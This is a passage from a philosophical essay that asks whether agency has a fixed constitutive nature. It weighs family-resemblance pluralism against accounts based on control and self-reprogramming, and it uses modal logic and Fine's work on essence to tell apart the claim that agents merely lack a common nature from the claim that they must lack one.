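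The formula also supports part of Walden's remark about games. If people are unlikely to be wrong about the nature of something they invented, then q is low for games, and failure is stronger evidence in their case. But that assumption may not hold. People also made languages, which Wittgenstein introduced games to explain, and linguists still argue about whether all languages share a structure that their speakers know nothing about.

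Kuusela's interpretation of section 77 of the *Investigations* suggests a more careful way to use past failures. When we can't define a word such as "good", Wittgenstein advises us to ask how we learned it and from what examples. The failure alone might only mean that we should try harder, but if we learned several different uses, we have an independent reason to think that no single definition covers them all. This advice is harder to follow with "agent". In ordinary English an agent is usually someone who sells houses or represents actors, and Millgram remarks that among analytic philosophers the word has become little more than a synonym for "person". People who learned it in a philosophy seminar learned it partly from the theories in dispute, so their usage is poor evidence for or against any of them.

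The pessimistic induction therefore supports a mild pessimism about agency's nature, somewhat stronger than Walden's reply suggests. Walden himself counts tentative pessimism as a consistent position. A mild pessimist doesn't expect the next constitutivist argument to work, but she can't reject it without reading it.

### Other evidence of variety

In *What are Actions?*, Zardai (2016) defends pluralism about action on different grounds, arguing that the title question has no single correct answer. One reason is that "action" can mean either a thing done or someone's doing of it. If two people each run four miles, they do the same thing, but there are two doings, each with its own time and place. He also argues that doings belong to different metaphysical categories, since some are events, some are causings and some are processes. Crossing a finish line is over in an instant, writing a sermon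 takes time, and getting a divorce is scattered across many times and places. Zardai divides the theories of the previous 80 years into ten main types, including those that identify actions with bodily movements and those that identify them with acts of will. He thinks each type fits some doings but none fits all.

If Zardai is right, it is a mistake to ask which category all actions belong to. But things in different categories can share features. A wedding is an event and a ring is an object, and both can be expensive. Zardai himself says that all doings involve the agent exercising some of her agential capacities, even when she only refrains from reacting to something. If a capacity is agential just because agents use it to act, this shared feature is trivial. If something more informative makes a capacity agential, then Zardai's pluralism includes a candidate for the nature of agency.

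Christopher Yeomans also favours pluralism about agency, which he discusses in *Many forms of doing* on OUPblog. The claim that doing has many forms is likewise compatible with a common nature, because we can ask what they are all forms of. Pacherie, for example, examines simple behaviour, conscious agency and joint agency, but also asks what minimal conditions the simplest behaviour must meet to count as agency.

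In biology, Samir Okasha distinguishes four concepts of an agent. An agent in the least demanding sense is anything whose activity has its source inside it. The most demanding sense requires the activity to express a prior intention. He places two concepts from other fields between these: the intelligent agent of artificial intelligence research, which responds flexibly to its surroundings, and the rational agent of economics. He thinks the concept from artificial intelligence best suits biologists who believe that organisms really are agents, although it doesn't capture what is special about organisms.

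These four concepts can apply to the same thing, and an ordinary adult probably satisfies all of them. It also seems that whatever satisfies one of the more demanding concepts satisfies the least demanding one, since a creature that acts on its intentions is the source of its own activity. If so, every agent on Okasha's list has an internal source of activity. That feature is not quite trivial, but it is very weak. The decay of a radium atom, for example, has no outside trigger either. Coliva describes a general difficulty with looking for a minimal core beneath a varied concept. The core is either too thin to pick out the right things or too thick for all of them to share. A constitutive feature does not have to pick out agents on its own, so a thin core could still be part of their nature. But a constitutivist could derive very little about how to live from so weak a feature.

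### Descent and common causes

In 1965, Maurice Mandelbaum used the family metaphor itself to reply to Wittgenstein, arguing against Morris Weitz and others who had applied Wittgenstein's idea to art. The members of a family may share no single trait, but they do have common ancestors. A stranger who has the family's nose, build and temperament is still not one of them. Common ancestry is a relation that we cannot see in people's faces. Wittgenstein's advice to look and see could therefore lead us to miss what unites a group if its members don't visibly display it.

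This is a good reply to anyone who infers that things have nothing in common because they look different, but it doesn't show that a hidden relation unites the members of every such group. Waismann thought that we have an urge to trace similar things to a common origin in the past, and he used an example from Goethe to show another way to understand similarity. Goethe noticed that a leaf and a stamen look little alike, but if we arrange the intermediate forms between them, we can see one as a modification of the other. Coliva explains that this comparison involves no hypothesis about an ancestor from which plants developed. We don't classify games by their ancestry either. If a child on a remote island invented a game, it would be a game even if it descended from no other.

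Common descent is an equally poor candidate for what unites agents. Animals have common ancestors, but so do oak trees, and a company that can act has no biological ancestors. A hidden relation between an agent and its movements is a more promising candidate. The standard theory, for example, relies on what caused a movement, which we can't see by looking at the movement itself. Its critics may be right that it is too narrow, but they can't show this just by pointing out that actions look different.

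Richard Boyd's work on natural kinds suggests another sort of hidden unity. Boyd argued that the members of some kinds have a cluster of features because certain causes tend to keep them together. Biological species are his best-known example. Tigers usually have stripes, four legs and a taste for meat, but a tiger that has lost a leg is still a tiger. No visible trait is essential. The traits go together because tigers interbreed, develop in similar ways and inherit from the same ancestors. In the toy case, Ann, Bob and Cleo would be a group of this sort if some process tended to produce a, b and c together, even though it never produced all three in any one of them. The process would also explain why members of the group typically have at least two of the three features, so the threshold would no longer be arbitrary.

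Agents may form such a cluster. Animals that pursue goals also tend to notice obstacles and learn from mistakes, and natural selection could explain why these capacities go together, since a goal is of little use to an animal that can't adjust its behaviour to reach it. Companies can have similar capacities, but laws, contracts and managers keep them together. We would then have one cluster in animals and another in companies, and would still need to explain why both are clusters of agents. Boyd's idea also gives constitutivists less support than it may seem to. Even if a single cause sustained the cluster in every actual agent, it would not follow that an agent must have that cause, just as it would not follow that an agent must be carbon-based if every actual agent were.

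### Control as a determinable

Mikayla Kelley, in *A Control Theory of Action*, accepts that actions vary as much as pluralists say, and cites Millgram's chapter on the point, but she thinks the variety has a structure that allows for unity. Philosophers use the term "determinable" for a property that comes in more specific forms, as colour comes in red and blue. The paints in a shop all have a colour, and they differ along the same dimensions of hue, brightness and saturation, even though no single shade is common to them all. Kelley proposes that action is movement that the mover controls, and that control is a determinable.

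On Kelley's account, a creature controls its own movement when it satisfies three conditions. First, it must aim at the movement, meaning that it represents the movement as something to bring about. It doesn't need language for this, and the aim need not be conscious. Second, its success must not be an accident. Kelley imagines one basketball player who can make an ordinary free throw when she is tired, cold or outdoors, and another who can bounce the ball in off the rim or the backboard as she chooses, but only in very precise circumstances. Neither succeeds by luck, though for different reasons. Third, the aim must help to explain the success in a way that makes it the creature's own. You don't control your digestion, for example, because even if you want to digest your lunch and reliably do, your wanting to has nothing to do with it.

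Because these conditions are so general, they cover cases that are exceptions to other theories. Kelley counts a leopard as acting when it adjusts its course throughout a chase, and also a frog when it shoots out its tongue, though it can't correct the tongue's path on the way. She even thinks that Davidson's climber, whose grip loosens because the thought of letting go unnerves him, has slight control over dropping his companion. He lacks the kind of control that intentional action requires, and he may have too little of any kind to count as acting. Kelley notes that Joshua Shepherd has a related account of control based on success rates, on which, roughly, a player who makes nine free throws out of ten has more control than one who makes three. Both accounts need a cut-off for how much control is enough, but this differs from requiring at least two of a, b and c, because the cut-off falls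 along a scale that measures one thing.

Kelley argues that some property must distinguish action in general. Different kinds of action involve different kinds of control, so no single kind of control can be that property. But she holds that whatever distinguishes each kind of action must be a form of whatever distinguishes action in general, and concludes that the property is control in general. A family-resemblance theorist can accept that different kinds of action involve different kinds of control and still reject the premise that their distinguishing features must be forms of one thing, because that premise assumes the unity in dispute. The features that make tennis and playing with dolls games, for example, need not be forms of one thing.

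The case for control therefore has to come from the account itself, which may contain a list of alternatives presented as a single condition. Success can avoid being an accident by holding up when circumstances change or by changing when the aim does. It can be the creature's own because its causes lie within the creature or because the creature uses something outside itself as a means. Still, in each case Kelley can say what the alternatives have in common without repeating them, just as we can say that mothers and fathers are both parents. That makes control the most plausible unifying feature so far. The least developed part of the account is the requirement that the aim belong to the creature and not just to a system within it, which Kelley leaves for further work.

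A pluralist can also object that control unites only some agents. Kelley's theory concerns action that succeeds by the agent's own standards. Tyler Burge holds that paramecia, ticks and hydras act without representing any goal, and their behaviour falls outside her theory. Kelley believes that all genuine action involves the agent's own standards, but she postpones the full argument. Until she gives it, the pluralist can say that she has limited her theory to the agents that control does unite.

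If she can justify the line, the family-resemblance claim is false, but constitutivists gain very little. Control over one's movements is so general a feature that we can't infer from it whether agents have to make plans, understand themselves or seek challenges.

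## The case that agency must lack a fixed nature

If every agent must control its own movements, agency has at least a thin constitutive nature. If agents merely happen to share this feature, the claim that agency must lack a fixed nature survives, but it still needs an argument that something about agency prevents it from having one. Walden looks for such an argument in Millgram's comparison of action with computer programming, in Kant, in Sartre, and in what Millgram says about how species adapt. Talbot Brewer's work on friendship and similar activities suggests another. Kant, Sartre and Brewer had other aims, so we have to ask how far their premises support this conclusion.

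### Action as an engineering problem

In a passage that Walden quotes from "Pluralism about Action", Millgram observes that the main rival theories of action are really models of process control. Each describes a way of organizing activity so that the right thing happens next. Vogler's steps and Bratman's policies are two examples. Programmers face a similar problem, because their instructions have to determine what the computer does next.

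In much early software, an instruction could send the computer to almost any other line of code, which could make long programs very hard to follow. Structured programming replaced most of these jumps with blocks that have one start and one end and fit inside larger blocks. Cooking can have the same structure. Chopping hazelnuts is a block inside making a salad, which is a block inside giving a dinner, and when the nuts are ready the cook goes back to the salad.

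Software lacked this structure until people invented it. Millgram infers that structured action is also an achievement, and so is not simply what actions turn out to be. He thinks it would be "crazy" for computer scientists to argue about which style of programming is metaphysically necessary, and that philosophers who argue about which control structure is essential to action are in much the same position. He thinks they should instead ask what control structures we can design and what we would gain from each.

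The argument, then, is roughly this:

1. Theories of action describe control structures.
2. Control structures are solutions to design problems, and people can invent new ones.
3. So no control structure is essential to action.

One weakness is that something can be both an achievement and essential. Carrying speech over a distance was an achievement, but it is essential to telephones, because nothing was a telephone until somebody managed it. Korsgaard could likewise agree that making oneself into a whole person is an achievement, and add that whatever people did before they managed it was mere activity. To answer her, Millgram also needs the premise that people were already acting before they structured their actions in this way. That seems plausible, since people who worked out a new way of acting were presumably doing something, but Korsgaard would dispute it.

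The comparison also raises the question of whether all software has something in common. COBOL and Lisp are very different languages, but all software consists of instructions that a computer can carry out. This may be trivial, since it is roughly what "software" means. The limits on what software can do are harder to dismiss. A result that Alan Turing proved in 1936 implies that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will ever stop. This limit is not a human invention, and no new style of programming will remove it.

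A defender of Millgram could reply that the theorem concerns a mathematical model. egdaylight, who writes about the history of computing, complains that pioneers of the field often confused real machines with their models, and stresses the distinction when discussing this problem. Real computers have finite memories, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. Still, the example shows how people can keep inventing new members of a kind while the kind has necessary features they can only discover.

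The obvious candidate for a feature that all agents share is that some control structure or other organizes what they do. Millgram's argument relies on this feature. A ball that the wind blows across a car park has no solution to the problem of organizing action, not even a poor one. His argument is therefore compatible with Kelley's theory, and counts only against philosophers who insist that every agent must have one particular form of control.

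Agents also differ from software in how they are redesigned. People invented structured programming for software, but someone who redesigns her own way of acting has to do it by acting. She must notice that her present methods aren't working, think of an alternative and stick with it long enough to see whether it helps. If she can go on redesigning herself, she keeps these abilities through every change, which makes them a better candidate for her nature than any of the structures she adopts.

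Millgram extends the engineering attitude well beyond action. According to Lumsden and Ulatowski's *Casting Light Upon the Great Endarkenment*, he regards metaphysics as "intellectual ergonomics", the design of devices that make reasoning manageable. He holds, for instance, that we use claims of necessity to tell people what not to think about. Because physicists have told us that perpetual motion is impossible, a patent office can ignore applications for machines that claim to achieve it. On this view, the statement that every agent must aim at self-understanding would be advice to ignore other ways of being an agent, and we could ask whether it was good advice. Someone who believes in fixed natures will reply that the patent office's policy is good only because the machines can't work. If so, we have to find out whether other ways of being an agent are possible before we can judge the advice.

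### Kant on leaving instinct behind

In his 1786 essay "Conjectural Beginning of Human History", Kant imagines how human beings first came to use reason. Walden quotes much of the story. At first, instinct guided people to some foods and away from others, and all went well as long as they obeyed it. Then someone departed from instinct, perhaps over a trifle. This first free choice probably went badly, but it revealed that human beings, unlike other animals, could choose their way of life. Their delight soon turned to anxiety, because instinct had directed them to particular things and they now faced infinitely many possibilities with no idea how to choose. Kant pictures the first free human being at the edge of an abyss, and he thinks that nobody could go back to obeying instinct after tasting freedom.

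Walden draws on the *Critique of Pure Reason* to explain why Kant would deny that reason could just take over instinct's job and tell us how to live. Earlier rationalists had thought of reason as like eyesight, a faculty for seeing truths such as those of geometry. Kant thought of it mainly as a critical faculty, which we use to question our judgements and guard against error. If reason only led us to nutritious food by a cleverer route, it would be one more instinct. Because we can use it to question whatever we are inclined to do, it does not settle us in one way of life. The passages Walden uses are almost entirely about theoretical reason, so applying them to the question of how to live takes some interpretation, but it fits the essay well.

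The premises are that instinct gives each other species its way of life, that reason frees human beings from instinct, and that reason puts no particular way of life in its place. It follows that no particular way of life is constitutive of rational agency. The must-lack claim is the stronger claim that rational agents have no fixed nature at all, and an unlimited range of options doesn't establish it. There are infinitely many even numbers, yet all are divisible by two. All the lives open to a rational agent could likewise have something in common. Kant's argument supplies a candidate, since each is the life of a creature that can question its own inclinations.

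Walden counts this as a constitutive feature of rational agency. A creature without it would not be a rational agent in Kant's sense, but unlike a squirrel's drive to hide nuts, it doesn't direct anyone toward a particular activity. Kant thought much more followed from reason, including a moral law that binds every rational being. He evidently saw no conflict between a free choice of life and a fixed standard for choosing.

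The argument also concerns only some agents. If a squirrel is an agent, zoologists can tell us much about what its agency consists in, and Kant's claims about reason would not change their findings. Kant may also have exaggerated how rigidly instinct governs other animals. In the 1950s, a young macaque on the Japanese island of Koshima began washing sweet potatoes before eating them, and others in her troop took up the habit. This is a small departure from instinct compared with becoming a monk or a banker, but if freedom from instinct comes in degrees, it is harder to argue that a creature that crosses some line has no fixed nature.

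### Sartre on what the facts leave open

Sartre thinks that instinct is only one of many things that do not determine how we live. He calls the given facts about a thing, such as its mass, history and causal powers, its "facticity". Walden gives the example of a knife, whose facticity settles what it is. A person also has a facticity, but it does not settle what kind of person she is. She can know everything about herself and the world and still wonder how to live. Sartre calls this experience transcendence, and thinks she can answer the question only through her choices and the projects that give her life meaning.

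Suppose a woman has run away from every danger she has faced. Her record is a fact about her, but she can't learn from it whether to run from the next one. If she says she will run because she is a coward, Sartre would accuse her of treating herself like the knife, as though her past had already determined her choice. Walden turns this into a claim about agency, suggesting that to be an agent is to constitute oneself rather than conform to a standard that existed beforehand.

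But the facts leave open whether the woman will be a coward, not whether she is an agent. According to Sartre, she is an agent because her facticity does not determine what she is. His argument relies on this positive feature, and Walden points out that it isn't trivial. We couldn't discover it by analysing the word "agent", since Sartre arrives at it by examining what it is like to have to choose. It also seems as fixed as any feature could be. Sartre's remark that people are condemned to be free describes a condition that none of their choices can remove.

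The experience of wondering how to live may not even show that the facts leave the matter open. If a friend who knows you well predicts that you will order the soup and shows you the prediction, you still have to decide what to order, even if the friend is right. Deliberation would therefore feel open whether or not the facts about you settled the outcome. The experience supports a claim about how a person must regard herself while she deliberates, which is weaker than a claim about what determines her nature.

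Korsgaard also believes that agents constitute themselves, but she argues that they can do so only by identifying with a universal principle. If she is right, there is only one way to make oneself an agent. Sartre would certainly reject this, but he could not refute it just by saying that our facticity leaves us undetermined. He would need a further argument to show that self-constitution has no fixed method.

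### Weeds, specialists and Piltdown Man

Millgram's other argument treats living things as solutions to the problem of producing species that suit the available niches. Walden quotes him on two familiar solutions. Weedy species invade one niche after another, but they are wasteful and not especially well adapted to any niche. Specialized species often fit a single niche very precisely, but they are fragile. A designer might therefore try to build a species that could spread into many niches by specializing in each.

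One such species would be Millgram's imaginary Piltdown Man. Soon after birth, a Piltdown Man identifies his surroundings and loads a suitable program, which contains the aims, standards and routines of a whole way of life. He then runs it until he dies. He might be a fisherman on the coast, a yak herder in the mountains or a merchant in a city. Unless an outside intelligence writes these programs, they must come from natural selection or a similarly slow process, so Piltdown Men can occupy only fairly stable niches. A Piltdown fisherman has no other way to live if the fish disappear.

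Millgram thinks human beings have a better design. We are serial hyperspecializers, who can take on an extremely narrow way of life, give it up and take on another. Lumsden and Ulatowski repeat one of his real examples, a dancer who went on to work for an architecture firm that specialized in theatres, moved to an IT department and later became vice-president of a bank. A serial hyperspecializer does not need to die and be replaced by a better-adapted successor when conditions change. And because people can write new programs for themselves, they can fit niches that are too narrow or too recent for natural selection to have prepared anyone for them.

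A Piltdown Man gets his ends from his program, so his practical reasoning only has to work out how to achieve them. Walden reports that Millgram thinks most philosophers picture human beings this way, which is why instrumentalism looks so natural to them. A serial hyperspecializer also has to decide which program to run. No program contains everything she needs to make this choice, because she may have to question the standards of the one she is running now.

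On Millgram's account, no particular program belongs to our nature as agents, and neither do the aims and standards that come with it. This requires the capacity to reprogram ourselves, which is the positive feature of the account. Walden thinks Millgram should treat only this capacity as constitutive. Millgram suggests that people use pleasure and pain to judge how well their ends are working out, but Walden doubts that every serial hyperspecializer would have to. He imagines a potential sadist deliberating whether to adopt a program in which pleasure and pain play a different role.

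However, the argument does not extend to all agents. Piltdown Man, if he existed, would mend his nets in order to catch fish and stay ashore because he saw a storm coming. It would be odd to deny that he was an agent merely because he could never become a banker. So an agent doesn't have to be able to reprogram itself, and Millgram's premises are about what sets one species apart. To reach a conclusion about agency itself, Millgram would need to show that human beings, squirrels and Piltdown Men share no constitutive feature as agents, and their different designs don't settle whether they do.

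### Lives in segments

The design argument works better against the idea that an agent must be unified. In *Segmented Agency*, Millgram directs it at all theories on which a healthy agent fits her goals, judgements and choices into one consistent pattern. He considers Bratman's the best of these theories. On Bratman's theory, self-governing policies hold a person together and determine where she stands. Millgram thinks that human agency is normally segmented. Someone can be well organized for years as a philosopher, then become a journalist and be well organized again by quite different standards. Philosophers have usually supposed instead that an agent who isn't unified is fragmented and that her life is falling apart.

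Millgram's main example is a Jewish philosophy professor in Germany in the 1930s. The professor follows the advice of his old doctoral supervisor, ignores outlandish rumours when making important decisions, and keeps politics out of his career. These policies are sensible at first. Then he loses the right to hold an academic job and has to wear a yellow star. His supervisor assures him that times will improve, and the rumours about what has happened to people who were "resettled" are outlandish enough that his policy is to ignore them. If he keeps to his policies, he will probably die. Millgram says that he should drop them immediately, and that if he does and flees, we will say he is thinking for himself.

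Bratman does not regard anyone's policies as permanent. But if his policies determine where the professor stands, and none of them gives him a reason to abandon the rest, it is hard to explain how abandoning them can be fully his own decision. One possible reply is that he can replace his policies one at a time, relying on the others as he does so. This works when the remaining policies enable him to recognize that something is wrong. Millgram designed the example so that they don't, and such situations clearly occur, because nobody can prepare a policy for what she can't anticipate.

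Philosophers often respond by thinking of a policy that would have saved the professor. Millgram answers that this confuses two claims. Every situation may have some policy that would handle it, but it doesn't follow that one policy would handle them all, just as having a key for every lock doesn't mean there is a master key. He also argues that nobody could understand such a universal policy, since it would have to cover specialized niches in terms that outsiders can't follow. The same difficulty arises outside academia. Lumsden and Ulatowski retell his story of standing on his roof with a roofer and being unable to understand what the man was telling him.

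Millgram compares these changes to scientific revolutions as Thomas Kuhn describes them. For long periods, scientists share standards for what counts as a good result, but in a revolution they have to replace some of those standards. If only the old standards could make their decisions rational, some of the greatest achievements in science would be irrational choices that happened to turn out well. He thinks a theory of agency goes wrong in the same way if it implies that a person can't discover, by her own thinking, that she has been fundamentally wrong.

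Millgram also questions whether policies speak for a person just because they hold her together. A book's covers hold it together, but we don't look to them for everything in the book. Police may help hold a state together, but they don't speak for it just by doing so. Children pick up policies from their parents, their friends and television, and there is no reason to expect these policies to be consistent. The children would have to sort them out before the policies could speak for them, and on Bratman's account it is unclear who would do the sorting.

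Millgram thinks people move between segments by responding to signals that their policies don't control. Boredom and frustration can be signs that it is time for someone to move on before she has any reason to by her current standards. She might hand in her resignation and say that she doesn't know why she did it. Velleman would be reluctant to call this a full-fledged action, because it makes no sense to her. Millgram thinks it may be self-government, although he does not suppose that such signals are always right. After she has adopted a new policy, old habits will persist for a while, and she'll have to catch herself and say that this isn't her policy any more. It is useful here to distinguish what is really hers from what merely happens in her mind, but the policy she counts as hers has barely taken hold.

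The example of the professor is persuasive against anyone who thinks that an agent must act from settled policies, but Bratman does not think this. Millgram agrees that Bratman's theory describes people quite well while they occupy a stable niche. Some changes also follow a policy, as a commuter may switch every evening from the standards of her office to those of her home and plan to switch back in the morning.

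Segmented lives give less support to the claim that agency must lack a fixed nature. Millgram says that if the usual theories of agency are correct, a person is the substrate of a series of agents rather than a single agent. But all the agents in the series could still have the same constitutive nature. The philosopher and the journalist she becomes have different aims, but both may plan, control their movements and try to make sense to themselves. Exceptions are more likely in the intervals between segments, when a person may act without most of the structure that these theories describe. Yet Millgram needs her to remain receptive to signs that things are going well or badly, because otherwise her move to a new niche would be no more her own doing than a ball's movement in the wind.

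### Do people really change specialisms?

Douglas (2018), in *Resisting the great endarkenment*, agrees that people today specialize to an extreme degree but doubts that many do so serially, moving from one specialty to another. Academics certainly don't, since a dissertation typically becomes the core of someone's research for the six years or so before a tenure decision, and by then she has spent nearly a decade building a reputation in one area. Invitations to give talks and review papers keep drawing her back to it. Few philosophers of science become ethicists, and far fewer historians become biochemists. Outside universities, personnel managers change companies but remain personnel managers. Many coal miners resist suggestions to retrain, and Douglas suspects that for many people, changing occupations would mean changing what they are.

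She admits that some of her evidence is anecdotal. Most statistics record changes of job, and people can change jobs without changing their specialism. Millgram could also reply that he is describing a capacity, which people can have without using. In *Segmented Agency*, he points out that the human body can break down its own muscle for energy during starvation, and that this ability is part of its design even in people who never go hungry. Similarly, a person who stays in one profession all her life may still be able to leave it. He adds that nearly everyone has already made several changes of this kind, because the goals and habits that suit a child in primary school are no use at university or at work.

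This is a good answer if everyone has the capacity, but Lumsden and Ulatowski think that the ability to change specialisms varies widely and that many people are closer to Piltdown Man than we would like to believe. They mention workers who can't adapt to new jobs when their skills become redundant. Great specialists may be stuck too. Bobby Fischer was a supreme chess player, but he doesn't appear to have been able to apply his intelligence successfully to anything else. If some people can't reprogram themselves, then either they are not agents, which is absurd, or the capacity is not constitutive even of human agency. Millgram might say that the capacity is typical of the species, as having two legs is, but a feature can be typical of a species without its members needing it to act.

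Douglas adds that hyperspecialization depends on institutions. Universities reward narrow expertise, but they could instead reward people for explaining their work to outsiders. Millgram writes as if specializing were simply our nature, whereas she thinks it results partly from arrangements we could change. Her objection counts against his description of human beings, but it fits well with his advice to treat ways of acting as engineering problems.

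Lumsden and Ulatowski suggest paying more attention to people who have several specialisms at once, which they call parallel hyperspecialization. They ask us to imagine two physicists who play golf. One thinks about her shots in terms of physics, though without exact calculations. The other has to shut physics out of his mind on the course and think in the terms his coach taught him, and he can't translate between those terms and physics. Millgram himself mentions a woman who divides her time between medical journalism, avant-garde art and a country house in a small town. She can't learn from any of these pursuits how much of it to give up for the others.

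Parallel hyperspecialization avoids most of Douglas's objection, since nobody has to change careers, and it challenges the idea that an agent is unified at any one time. But it is weaker evidence that agency must lack a fixed nature than serial hyperspecialization would be. A Piltdown Man who loaded three incompatible programs in childhood and ran all of them until he died would be disunified, but his way of life would still be fixed.

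### Activities that change as we understand them

Talbot Brewer, who does not appeal to evolution, focuses on activities that people come to understand better by taking part in them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his view with two friends who take a motorcycle trip to Las Vegas and, some years later, choose plants together in a hardware shop, perhaps because something about the trip made them rethink what they were doing with each other. On Brewer's view, part of a good friendship is that the friends keep deepening their sense of what it is about and what makes it worthwhile. He calls such activities dialectical, and he also counts conversation, philosophy and living one's life among them. He reserves the word "action" for humbler activities that aim at a result pictured in advance, such as buying a bag of compost.

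Brewer thinks that friendship can't be explained by desires for definite states of affairs to come about, which is how many philosophers would explain what the friends do. The content of such a desire would have to stay the same, but the friends' sense of what draws them to each other keeps developing. They also aren't working toward a future friendship, because they are already friends. Their situation differs, too, from that of people who want to be entertained this evening and have to choose a film before they can buy tickets. Those people can stop thinking about what they want once they have chosen, but a friend who stopped paying attention to how the friendship was developing would give the other cause for complaint.

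Brewer holds that practical reasoning is also a dialectical activity. Someone deciding what to do is usually already in the middle of something, like an author looking over a half-written book and trying to work out how to complete the thought. She can't survey all the relevant considerations at the start, since some become clear only as she goes on. Brewer thinks this also explains why we are reluctant to let others do our practical reasoning for us. If deliberating about a friendship is part of being a friend, a person who handed over all such decisions would give up some of the friendship.

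If practical reasoning is like this, nobody can now spell out completely what it is to do it correctly. A defender of the must-lack claim could then argue that agency can't have a fixed nature. On this argument, being an agent, in the sense that matters to ethics, means guiding one's life by practical reasoning, and what practical reasoning is depends partly on agents' understanding of it, which will keep developing. The encyclopedia does not attribute this conclusion to Brewer, but it naturally extends his view. It also has an advantage over the arguments from Kant and Sartre, because they describe a creature free to choose among lives, while Brewer's account suggests that the activity of choosing could itself change.

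Still, understanding something differently does not always change it. Zoologists understand squirrels much better than they did two centuries ago, but squirrels have not changed as a result. Friendship depends more on how people think of it, since friends who come to see their friendship as looking after each other will probably start to behave differently. The argument works only if practical reasoning is like friendship in this respect, even at its most basic level. Perhaps people only keep discovering new kinds of reason, while what it is to respond to a reason stays the same.

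Brewer's own description makes this worry harder to avoid, because he says that the understanding gets deeper and better. If the friends now get right something they used to get wrong, then it seems there was already a truth about their friendship to find. If their conception merely changes, it is unclear why the later one is an improvement. Brewer could reasonably answer that the standards for a better understanding also emerge along the way, just as the author may not know what would count as a good ending until she has written most of the book. This would leave practical reasoning open in a fairly strong sense.

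Even then, much of what agents do would fall outside the argument. A cat that stalks a bird is not trying to reach a deeper understanding of stalking. Brewer thinks that actions like buying compost usually make little sense apart from some dialectical activity, such as a friendship, but a person with no friends can buy compost too. The positive feature his account attributes to us is that we try to understand what we are doing and why it is worth doing. This is richer than the self-understanding Velleman has in mind, because it includes what is good about the activity. But Velleman is trying to describe the constitutive nature of agency, and a philosopher who wanted to use Brewer against him would have to explain why this feature is not part of that nature.

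## How the two denials differ, and whether the stronger one defeats itself

Kant, Sartre, Millgram and Brewer all describe creatures whose way of life is open in some respect, and each gives those creatures a positive feature, such as the ability to question their inclinations. These descriptions count against the must-lack claim if it means that agents have no such feature in common, but they may support it if it means something narrower. To tell which, we need to state the claim and its rivals more exactly.

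### Four positions

Let C(F) be the claim that, necessarily, every agent has the feature F. If we write □ for "necessarily" and A for "is an agent", then

C(F) = □∀x(Ax → Fx).

C(F) is false if an agent could have lacked F, even if no agent ever lacks it. Millgram observes that theorists of agency usually make claims of the form C(F). They present a theory as an account of what agency is, and so imply that nothing could be an agent without fitting it.

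Some features make C(F) true too easily. Every agent is necessarily able to act, and every agent is also necessarily such that there are infinitely many prime numbers, since there would be infinitely many whatever agents were like. *Essence and Modality* (Fine 1992) uses necessary truths like the one about primes to argue that what is necessarily true of a thing may have nothing to do with what the thing is. Ignoring the features that everything has doesn't solve the problem. "Can act and is such that there are infinitely many primes" doesn't apply to stones, but the part about primes adds nothing about agents. A feature can also be substantive and still irrelevant. If every agent so far has lived in the same galaxy, nobody would say that this is what unites them.

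Let F stand only for contentful features, meaning those that are neither trivial nor irrelevant and could help explain why something is an agent. Making plans, seeking challenges and controlling one's own movements qualify. Let E[p] mean that p follows from what agency is, and let S[p] mean that it is settled that p. Something can be settled without being known. For example, it is settled whether Julius Caesar ate breakfast on the day he died, although nobody knows whether he did.

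| Position | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Definite nature | There is a contentful feature that every agent must have. | ∃F C(F) |
| Family resemblance | Whatever contentful feature we choose, some actual agent lacks it. | ∀F ∃x(Ax ∧ ¬Fx) |
| Must-lack | It follows from what agency is that there is no contentful feature every agent must have. | E[∀F ¬C(F)] |
| Unsettled nature | For each disputed feature, it is settled neither that every agent must have it nor that this is false. | ¬S[C(F)] ∧ ¬S[¬C(F)], for each disputed F |

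The table leaves out the overlapping similarities that are also part of the family-resemblance claim, because the two denials differ over the claim's negative part. That part can be true even if no single agent lacks every feature. In the toy case, Ann, Bob and Cleo each lack only one of the three features.

### Why "necessarily" does not separate the denials

Walden says that games in fact lack a unifying feature, whereas on the stronger view agency must lack one. On the usual assumptions about necessity, the obvious way to express this difference does not work. It says that both views deny that agency has a constitutive nature and that the must-lack claim adds "necessarily", but the addition makes no difference. The derivation below is neither Walden's nor Fine's, but it uses only standard modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility. It starts with any contentful feature F and the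 assumption that the family-resemblance claim is true.

1. Some actual agent lacks F.
2. Whatever is actual is possible, so it is possible for an agent to lack F. In other words, C(F) is false.
3. Whatever is possible is necessarily possible, so it is necessarily possible for an agent to lack F. In other words, C(F) is necessarily false.

Since F could have been any contentful feature, C(F) is necessarily false for every such feature. Step 3 relies on the characteristic principle of the modal logic S5, that whatever is possible is necessarily possible. Black swans illustrate the principle's appeal. They exist, so it is possible for a swan to be black, and it would still have been possible if none had ever evolved.

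Someone could object that the conclusion covers only the features that actually exist, and that if there had been others, one of them might have been constitutive of agency. This objection fails if features, like numbers, would have existed however things had gone. Even if it succeeds, it isn't specific to agency. The last two steps also don't depend on our reasons for rejecting C(F), so anyone who thinks that agency has no constitutive nature has to say that it necessarily has none.

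S5 is the received view about this kind of necessity, but *The Reduction of Necessity to Essence* (Ditter 2019) gives a reason to doubt it. Fine proposes that a truth is necessary when it holds in virtue of the nature of all objects. Roughly, if there had been more objects, their natures might have ruled out something that the natures of the actual objects allow, so what is possible might have been impossible. Fine blocks this by adding the axiom that it is in the nature of the objects there are to be all the objects there are. Ditter shows that, in Fine's system, this axiom conflicts with another plausible principle about essence. A modified axiom avoids the conflict and preserves S5, but Ditter concludes that Fine's proposal fits better with S4, a system without the principle in step 3.

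If Ditter is right, a defender of the family-resemblance claim can deny that agency necessarily lacks a nature. But "necessarily" would still be the wrong word for the difference Walden has in mind, because on Fine's proposal the nature of any object can make a truth necessary, even if that object has nothing to do with agency.

### Where a necessity comes from

The two denials differ over why agency has no constitutive nature, and Fine explains in his paper why this difference can't be described in terms of necessity. His best-known example is Socrates and the set whose only member is Socrates. On the standard view, this set exists whenever Socrates does, so he necessarily belongs to it if he exists. But belonging to the set is not part of what Socrates is, since we could fully understand what a person is without having heard of sets. Having Socrates as its member is part of what the set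 is, so the necessary truth that he belongs to it comes from the set's nature rather than from his.

We can't recover such sources from a list of necessary truths. Fine compares the list to a record of everything that at least one member of a community believes, from which we couldn't work out who believes what. He also imagines two philosophers who agree about everything that is necessary for a person, her mind and her body. Both accept, for example, that she necessarily has her particular body and that it necessarily belongs to her. One thinks of the body as an abstraction from the person, so he regards belonging to her as part of the body's nature. The other thinks of the person as an abstraction from the body. They disagree about what depends on what, and no further fact about necessity would settle their disagreement.

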